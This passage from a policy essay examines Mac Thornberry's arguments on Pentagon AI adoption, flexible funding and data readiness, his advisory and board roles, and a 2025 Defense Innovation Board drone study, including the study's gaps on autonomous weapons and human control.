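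Thornberry had expected companies to stay away because the government was slow and difficult to work with. Anthropic got past those obstacles, then fell out with the government over who decides how the military may use a model. Quicker contracts and flexible budgets would not have resolved that dispute. A commentator in Fortune (2026) wrote that control matters even more than speed or capability in an AI arms race. Another, writing for Fox News, wanted the government to own its core military algorithms instead of leasing them.

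There is a case for the Pentagon's position, since a commander can't easily plan around a supplier that may object to a lawful operation. But under government ownership, the armed forces would lose much of what makes commercial AI attractive, because the companies with the strongest models constantly replace them with better ones. A ban is also hard to reconcile with the "voluntary partnerships" that Thornberry described in 2021. A company that expects punishment for setting conditions may give in or avoid defense work altogether. The Anthropic case shows that Thornberry's argument needed to explain what happens when a willing company and the Pentagon disagree about how its AI is used, which he had not done.

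### Usable data and the failed audits

Asked what the Pentagon should do first, Thornberry said it should get its data and computer systems ready, a task he admitted was not glamorous. As an example, he cited the Pentagon's long failure to pass a financial audit, which members of Congress had criticized for years. When they looked into the cause, they found a large number of systems that "can't talk to each other", so nobody could put together a complete picture of what the Pentagon owned and spent.

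In *Can We Buy Like We Talk?* (2023), a chapter in a book on defense budgeting, Thornberry wrote that AI could make equipment maintenance more efficient and keep more equipment available for use. To predict when an aircraft part will fail, a model needs that aircraft's flight, repair and spare-parts records. If three offices keep those records in formats that don't match, even a good model can't learn from them.

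The comparison has limits, because the Pentagon could pass an audit and still lack the data for many military uses of AI. A model that identifies vehicles in drone footage has to learn from labeled images taken in the kinds of places where troops will use it, and better accounting does not produce those images. Stanley (2026), in written testimony to the House as the Pentagon's AI chief, recalled that before Maven, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. The Pentagon had plenty of footage but no good way to process it. Thornberry's host, Scale, prepares this kind of data as a business, so his advice was convenient for the company. But the AI commission had given the same advice, and he credited it.

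Thornberry doubted the claim that China will inevitably win in AI because it has more data. He said China's data came from surveillance cameras, a system for grading citizens on how cooperative they are, and theft from the United States. "I think the innovation is in the United States," he said, and the country needed only enough usable data to train and run its own systems. His view seems right for most military purposes, since footage of pedestrians in Chinese cities is useful for recognizing faces but won't help a navy find submarines.

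### Autonomous weapons and misinformation

Thornberry raised autonomous weapons himself, as part of what he called the values issue. He told Valentine that people say China will have weapons that "basically fire at will, no human in the loop", and ask whether the United States will have to match them. He did not answer the question. He praised the AI commission for working out how the country could advance in AI while staying true to its values and not losing to its rivals.

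Thornberry praised the commission's analysis in general but did not say whether he accepted its position on such weapons, which was to oppose a ban and require a human to authorize their use. It would be reasonable to infer that he did. He also did not say which values should take priority if they conflict with military advantage. For example, if a human decision takes ten seconds and an enemy system needs one, a country may have to accept a disadvantage to keep the human.

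He also worried that foreign governments could frighten the public about AI. Most people use AI on their phones without thinking about it, he said, and are fairly easy to scare with misinformation. China or Russia might spread an alarming story that "could set back our AI efforts in ways that they could not achieve directly".

This came partly from experience. At a 2023 conference, published that year as *The View from Congress*, Thornberry described town hall meetings in Texas where people were in tears because they believed the military was coming to take their guns. A few years later he read in The New York Times that Russian bots had been spreading the rumor. He gave no comparable example for AI, and the best-known American opposition to military AI at the time, the Google protest, came from the company's own staff. A government that blames foreign propaganda for public fear may overlook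 people who have good reasons to be afraid. Thornberry's remedy was at least mild. He wanted a public discussion of what is true about AI and what people should watch out for, and he did not propose restricting speech.

Thornberry did not discuss loss of human control over AI systems in the interview or in his op-eds, podcast, chapter and talk from 2021 to 2023.

### What he wanted from Congress

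The Pentagon normally has to request money about two years before spending it. Thornberry told Valentine that this cycle was "just not going to cut it" for technology that changes so quickly. He traced the problem to Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who introduced the Pentagon's budgeting system in the early 1960s, when it mainly bought large pieces of hardware. He favored a pool of money for AI that officials could spend flexibly, provided they told Congress exactly how they had spent it.

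He had given the details in the summer of 2021 in an op-ed in The Hill, *How Congress must reform its budget process to compete against China*, which endorsed four of the AI commission's proposals. The most concrete was a $200 million AI fund, under the Pentagon's research chief, to help companies cross the "valley of death", the period, often lasting years, between a successful prototype and the first budget with money to buy the product. A small company may run out of cash while it waits. The fund would have equaled less than 0.2 percent of the $112 billion President Biden had requested for defense research and development for 2022.

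The other three proposals would have changed the rules for larger sums. The first was a trial in which officials would manage similar programs as a group, or portfolio. The second was a single appropriation for software. Congress funds research, purchases and operations separately, a distinction known as the "color of money". This makes little sense for software, which engineers keep rewriting after troops start using it. The third was a trial of budgeting by mission, in which the Pentagon would choose one military problem and move money between the services to solve it.

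In the 2023 chapter, Thornberry explained how a portfolio would work. Congress would approve a sum for a category such as AI applications. The program office could then buy anything in that category without asking again, but would have to report every purchase.

Flexible funding is of little use if it arrives late. Thornberry wrote in the same chapter that the government had run on temporary spending bills in all but three of the previous 46 years, which wastes money and disrupts planning. In the interview, he asked Congress to resist the temptation to cut the Pentagon's information technology budget, because the work on data depends on it.

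He also wanted "a bunch of hearings" on where the country stood in AI and how the military, the intelligence agencies and the rest of government could use it ethically. He thought Congress could bring together people with different views and help form a national consensus. Rev's *Military Innovation Hearing*, a transcript from 2026, shows a House panel questioning three senior Pentagon technology officials, including Stanley, in their first public hearing before the panel. That is useful oversight, but all three witnesses worked for the Pentagon, and the kind of hearing Thornberry described would also need some critics of the department.

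### Whether a race with China weakens safety

Thornberry's language of urgency invites the objection that if losing to China would be a disaster and there is no time to waste, any extra test can look like a dangerous delay. China's officials can reason the same way about the United States, and each side's haste then justifies the other's. Events since 2021 have strengthened this objection. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* on a September hearing in Washington where critics made the same complaint about targeting. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, asked Congress in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) to write protections for safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations into the 2027 defense act.

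Given the critics' point about targeting, the phrase "human in the loop" can be misleading. A person may formally approve every strike without having time to check whether the machine has identified the target correctly.

The best reply is that fast adoption and safety often depend on the same work. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* calls the choice between faster adoption and responsible use "a false dichotomy". Much of Thornberry's own program supports this. Compatible systems, clean data, and contact between developers and troops make a model quicker to field and less likely to fail. Stanley told the House that the older, slower approach had kept developers and troops apart and too often produced systems that were obsolete on arrival or solved the wrong problem.

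This reply is convincing for maintenance, logistics and most office work, where a delay of a few minutes does little harm and a person can correct a mistake. It is much weaker for targeting, where speed is the military advantage and every check reduces it. Thornberry did not separate these uses in 2021. His argument would be stronger if he had, since most of the benefits he described, including better maintenance, health care and farming, don't depend on making lethal decisions faster.

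### Whether flexible funding weakens Congress

Under the Constitution, the government can spend only what Congress appropriates by law. Thornberry quoted the clause in his 2023 chapter and said the country should not give up the separation of powers. But Congress's main power over the Pentagon is its control of money, and he was asking it to give up some of that control in advance and read about the results after the Pentagon had spent the money.

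At the 2023 conference, Michael Brown, who had run the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, told Thornberry that he supported flexible funding, but that a staff member on an appropriations committee would see it as a loss of power and "fight that like hell". Thornberry answered that portfolio funding probably couldn't work across the whole budget, and that Congress should start with a few areas where the need was obvious, such as software and AI applications. He was encouraged that Ken Calvert, the new chairman of the House subcommittee on defense appropriations, had already created a small innovation fund with loose rules. He also called the idea "the nose under the tent", which is unlikely to reassure anyone worried that larger changes would follow.

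A better defense of his position is that the present system gives Congress less control than it seems to. According to the Hudson Institute's *The Pentagon Needs Budget Agility to Compete with China*, moving money between programs or categories requires the approval of four congressional committees, and managers often can't take money away from a failing program for more than two years. China's armed forces, by contrast, receive money in blocks that roll over from year to year. Under the US system, Congress can therefore approve a detailed plan and keep paying for it after it starts to fail. With a portfolio, Congress would still set the total and the purpose, and it could cut the fund the next year if officials had used it badly.

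That defense depends on someone reading the reports, and comments in the same 2023 discussion suggest they may not. Thornberry said that one of his greatest failures as chairman was trying to reduce the number of reports Congress demands from the Pentagon. He would persuade a member to drop a bad amendment by offering a report in exchange, so the number kept growing. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he had signed hundreds of reports and never saw them have any impact. If reports on flexible funds had as little effect, Congress would have given up real control over those funds without gaining useful oversight.

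A $200 million fund is small enough to risk this, and it could show whether members of Congress pay attention to the reports. In the 2021 op-ed, Thornberry also asked Congress and the Pentagon to agree on how to measure the fund's success, which would make the reports harder to ignore. For a much larger fund, Congress would need a fixed date on which it had to review the results and vote again. Eric Schmidt suggested something close to this at the 2018 hearing when he proposed regular reviews.

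## Advisory work since Congress and the 2025 drone study

Since leaving Congress in January 2021, Thornberry has advised the Pentagon, a think tank on technology competition and several companies that sell to the military. The most detailed work from this period is a drone study that he presented to the Defense Innovation Board in January 2025. Its main advice was that the Pentagon should stop waiting for the perfect drone and buy large numbers of the ones it could get.

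### Company boards and a think tank

The Chertoff Group (2021), a security consulting firm, announced Thornberry as a senior advisor in April 2021, three months after he left office. Later that month he joined the board of CAE USA, which sells flight simulators and training to the armed forces. Because its parent company is Canadian, CAE USA operates under a security agreement with the US government that requires a majority of outside directors. According to CAE (2021), Thornberry became one of five outside directors who make sure the company follows American security and export rules. By March 2024 he chaired the board.

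Booz Allen Hamilton is a much larger contractor that sells the Pentagon consulting, cybersecurity, engineering and AI services. It appointed Thornberry a director from April 1, 2024 (Booz Allen, 2024). In the year to March 2026 the company paid him $345,089, including $120,000 in cash and the rest in stock, according to Booz Allen's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). Its board nominated him for another term that June, citing his knowledge of defense policy and purchasing.

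He is also a director of Fortinet Federal, which sells network security to the government. CesiumAstro (2023), which makes communications equipment for satellites and aircraft, took him on as a strategic advisor. *The Honorable Mac Thornberry*, his WestExec biography, lists him as a principal at the Washington consulting firm. It also lists him as chair of two advisory boards, one at the research organization RAND and one at the technology institute of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group for defense contractors.

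Some of these companies stand to gain if the Pentagon buys technology faster and with fewer approvals, as Thornberry recommends. He already had his seat at CAE USA when he publicly argued for military AI in 2021. The seats give him a financial interest in the subject, but they can't explain his views, since he had argued for faster adoption since the 1990s.

His think-tank work grew out of the AI commission. Eric Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in October 2021 to continue the commission's work with private backing. SCSP studies how the United States can compete with China in AI and other technologies and publishes recommendations for the government. SCSP's *Who We Are* shows that its chief operating officer and chief of staff both came from the commission's staff. In August 2026 that page still listed Thornberry as one of four members of the board of advisors.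 Another is Michèle Flournoy, who sits with him on Booz Allen's board.

According to SCSP (2021), Thornberry attended the advisors' first meeting on October 26, 2021, where the staff presented research plans for six panels on defense, intelligence, foreign policy, the economy, society and future technology. SCSP (2022) reports that at the second meeting, Henry Kissinger talked about a similar project he had worked on for the Rockefellers, and the advisors discussed China and how technology could support democracy.

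By 2023 the meetings had turned to Ukraine and large language models. SCSP (2023) reported that the March speakers included Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University. The June meeting covered generative AI, biotechnology and the war, and SCSP (2023) listed staff from OpenAI and Anthropic among the presenters. SCSP's accounts of all four meetings quote Schmidt and the chief executive but not Thornberry. The accounts are evidence of what he heard about AI, but not that he helped write SCSP's reports.

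### The Defense Innovation Board

In early 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin suspended the Defense Innovation Board, Schmidt's old board, along with the Pentagon's other advisory boards, while his staff reviewed them. The Defense Innovation Board met again on October 17, 2022, with former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg as chair. Reilly (2022), in *Defense Innovation Board membership includes Thornberry, Roper, Gordon*, listed Thornberry among seven other members.

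The board's last meeting under Bloomberg was on January 13, 2025, a week before President Trump's second inauguration. Bloomberg said that the members had met almost 750 people and made more than 150 recommendations on eight subjects, and that the Pentagon had carried out 40 percent of the initial ones by the end of 2024 (Defense Innovation Board, 2025, transcript). Thornberry presented the drone study that afternoon and resigned the same day, according to Bertuca's *Bloomberg and others exit DOD advisory boards as Trump returns to White House* (2025). Bloomberg and another member, Mike Mullen, resigned later that week. Breaking Defense's *Despite high-profile exits, most Defense Business, Innovation Boards intact* (2025) described the departures as voluntary.

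### The drone study and its diagnosis

The Defense Innovation Board's study, *A Pathway to Scaling Unmanned Weapons Systems*, covers armed and military drones in the air, on land and at sea. Thornberry worked on it with Mullen; Sue Gordon, a former deputy head of national intelligence; and Charles Phillips, a software executive. The Pentagon's research office formally requested the study on October 17, 2024, and gave the board 120 days. The board finished in 88, though it had begun interviews before the request arrived.

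The members and staff interviewed more than 150 people, including Pentagon officials, service members, technical experts and founders of drone companies. Many of the interviews were anonymous. The founders want bigger orders, so their complaints about small ones warrant some caution, but the board also heard from soldiers and airmen who could not get enough drones or enough time to fly them.

The 2025 drone study concluded that the United States had once led in military drones but had lost ground to other countries because it bought too few. Many Pentagon offices were each experimenting with small numbers of drones, and companies had to guess which designs the services would eventually want. One company told the board that it had supplied roughly 1,000 "Group 3" drones (a middle class that can weigh up to 1,320 pounds) in a year without a single order above 100. A manufacturer in that position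 can't buy motors and batteries in bulk or justify new factory machinery, so each drone costs more and arrives later.

The Pentagon's main attempt to fix this was Replicator, a program that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. According to Brookings (2025), she wanted to field large numbers of autonomous drones within two years, each cheap enough to lose in combat. The Defense Innovation Board praised the program but expected it to buy only a few thousand of any one model.

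The board defined "scale" as having enough drones in the hands of troops, with a steady supply in wartime and at a sustainable cost, to contribute meaningfully to military success. That is a sensible aim, but the board never said how many drones would be enough, so nobody could use the definition to decide whether to order 5,000 or 500,000.

### Why the forces need drones to learn what they need

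Thornberry told the January meeting that the military was caught in "a bit of a catch-22". A service normally has to settle its requirements before it can buy in quantity, but the services can't know what they need from drones until they have used a lot of them in exercises and war games. His answer was to "buy a lot of something and just get going".

Several people told the board that questions of organization, training and tactics were holding the military back more than the technology was. For example, a battalion with only six drones can teach its soldiers to fly them, but it can't find out how many operators it would need if it lost fifty drones a day, who should carry the spare batteries, or how to keep the drones out of the way of its own artillery.

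The services often couldn't fly the drones they had, so more drones alone would not have solved this. The study describes an experimental Army company assigned to test drones under field conditions. It could not fly several systems at once, had limited hours on those available, and was not allowed to train with expendable drones. The board put much of the blame on local commanders and training centers, which understandably worried about soldiers' safety. The only people it found with enough room for test flights were in Ukraine or had a personal contact at a private airfield.

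The drone packages the Army was buying also included too few spares for the parts that wore out most often, and units faced restrictions on printing or ordering their own. Soldiers had only informal ways to report such problems up the chain of command. If the Army had bought ten times as many drones without fixing these problems, it would have learned less than Thornberry hoped.

### The five groups of recommendations

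To make its demand for drones clear, the board wanted the Pentagon to publish an unclassified account of how it would use them, with approximate budgets and purchase targets, while keeping its tactics secret. It also proposed a faster way to write requirements for cheap technology that changes quickly. The board also wanted the Pentagon to put some drones in the same supply class as mortar rounds and artillery shells, so that units would expect to use them up and order more, and the Pentagon would stockpile them.

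**Funding.** Thornberry told the meeting that companies will not invest "based on a press release". The board asked Congress for flexible funding, which he had promoted since 2021, so that a program manager could switch from a disappointing design to a better one. It also wanted the Pentagon to pick successful manufacturers, give them longer contracts, and commit to a purchase in each competition it held.

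Companies were already competing to cut prices. The Pentagon needed low prices to use drones in large numbers, but they also made investors less willing to pay for new factories, so the board, with unusual frankness, advised officials to consider "creation of investor value" when they chose what to fund. Larger and more predictable orders would help both the Pentagon and investors. But a return for investors is a poor reason to choose one drone over another, and the board did not explain how much weight to give it.

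Each service was running its own drone projects, so the board proposed a single joint office under the defense secretary's staff to reduce duplication and set common standards. Hicks had personally pushed Replicator along, but Thornberry pointed out that a deputy secretary can't do that for every program. His precedents for moving fast were the Covid vaccine program and the mine-resistant trucks that the Pentagon rushed to Iraq and Afghanistan. The board also wanted to halve the time allowed for low-rate initial production, the small first run before full production, and to overlap design, testing and the writing of requirements.

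Drones depend on batteries and small electric motors that come largely from China. In 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker, over its sales to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio ran so short of batteries that it had to ration them and put certain Pentagon customers ahead of commercial ones. The board wanted the Pentagon to trace only the most vital and vulnerable parts, because the suppliers are ordinary commercial companies and the paperwork for tracing every part would raise prices and drive new firms away. It also wanted the Pentagon to help manufacturers agree on common components that American factories could make in larger volumes.

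The Pentagon has little power over the raw materials because, by its own estimate, it accounts for less than 0.1 percent of world demand for critical minerals.

**Manufacturing.** The board proposed common hardware and software standards, so that parts from one company's drone would fit another's. This extends the modular design requirement that Thornberry put into law for major weapons in 2016. The board was most impressed by a Pentagon research project to develop standard drone designs and give them to American manufacturers for free. Factories that normally make other products could then build drones in a war, and would not need steady military orders to stay open.

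The members approved the recommendations by five votes to none, with Will Roper, a former Air Force purchasing chief, recused.

### The risk of buying drones that soon go out of date

The main argument against buying drones early and in bulk is that they may be useless by the time a war starts, and the money would no longer be available for something better. In Ukraine, both sides keep finding new ways to jam each other's drones and to get around the jamming. The board accepted part of this argument, writing that drone technology changes far faster than government budgets.

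The board argued that drone hardware has matured. Manufacturers understand the parts well and can copy them, and "hardware evolution has slowed". Software changes quickly, so the board wanted every drone the Pentagon buys to be able to receive continuous updates. Modular parts and flexible funding would help the Pentagon keep up with changes in the hardware. Thornberry added that if the country waited for a conflict to begin, it would be too late to build enough drones.

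This is a good answer to outdated software, but some of the changes in Ukraine have been physical. Both armies now fly drones that unwind a fiber-optic cable behind them, because a jammer can't block a signal that travels through a cable. A software update can't add the cable to a drone in a warehouse. The study is also inconsistent about the technology's maturity. It denies in its main text that the problem involves "unknown and untested technologies", but refers in an appendix to "new and relatively untested" ones. The difference matters because Thornberry's own 2016 rule was that formal programs should wait for mature technology.

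His case is much stronger for training than for stockpiles. Soldiers can use two-year-old drones to learn how to organize a drone unit, supply it and replace its losses, so those drones are useful even if they are never used in combat. Stockpiled drones have to work against whatever the enemy has when war comes. The board recommended buying for both purposes but did not say how many drones each would need. The free standard designs it proposed may be the better protection against aging, since a country that can start production quickly doesn't have to store as many finished drones.

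### What the study left out about autonomy

In the Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference*, the research office wrote that AI would enable new kinds of drone combat and that large coordinated swarms might soon be possible. It asked for a plan to help the American "autonomy industry" grow. The board's recommendations do not cover AI or swarms, and neither they nor the five appendices address when a person must approve an attack.

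Thornberry did not bring up the subject at the meeting either. The only reference to AI in the transcript came from Hicks, who named Google AI as one of the places the Pentagon had recruited from.

The omission is partly a matter of scope, because the research office had asked mainly about production and purchasing, and the Pentagon already had a separate policy on autonomous weapons. But the number of drones affects how much control people can keep over them. If each drone needs a pilot, a force with 100,000 drones in use needs a huge number of pilots. The alternative is software that lets one person direct many drones. Jamming adds to the pressure for such software, because a drone that loses contact with its pilot has to act on its own or fail. The board recommended that operators work on drones full-time but did not consider how many drones one operator could responsibly supervise.

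The comparison with mortar rounds has the same gap. It works for supply, since an army expects to use up both, but a mortar crew aims before firing, while an autonomous drone may choose its target after launch. Testing is one of the main safeguards for such a weapon. The board wanted testing to overlap with development and senior leaders to decide which risks to accept, but it set no minimum for testing drones that select their own targets. Its proposed joint process for certifying weapons would have been a natural place to include one. The study brought Thornberry no closer to answering whether to match Chinese autonomous weapons, a question he had left open in 2021.

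### Drone policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration soon adopted policies that resembled several of the recommendations. On June 6, 2025, the president signed an executive order on drones that called for faster testing, and the Pentagon followed with its own policy. The Heritage Foundation's *Good News and Bad News About Changed U.S. Military Drone Policy* welcomed the Pentagon's policy because it made small drones easier to buy and encouraged units to test and experiment with them. These changes bear directly on Thornberry's catch-22. The foundation, a conservative think tank, still thought Russia and China were ahead in the military use of drones. It counted 14 American companies making 20 models approved for the armed forces.

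By March 2026 the Pentagon had a program called Drone Dominance, with its own manager and a senior advisor. Both appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) with the general in charge of a separate Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The committee introduced all three as leaders of the Pentagon's work on drones and gave particular attention to the smallest class, which weighs less than 20 pounds. The Pentagon had thus put named officials in charge, as Thornberry wanted, but had divided the work between at least two organizations, whereas the board had proposed a single office.

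None of this shows that officials were following the study. The war in Ukraine had persuaded many people that the United States needed more drones, and Replicator was already under way when the board began its work. The new administration also had little attachment to the board. In April 2025, three months after Thornberry left, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the removal of all members of the Pentagon's main advisory boards, saying he wanted "fresh thinking" (Maher, 2025, *Pentagon orders sweeping cuts of DOD advisory group members*).

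In January 2026 Hegseth approved merging the Defense Innovation Board with the older Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, according to the War Department (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. The new board's website still has the drone study, under *Defense Innovation Board Products*.
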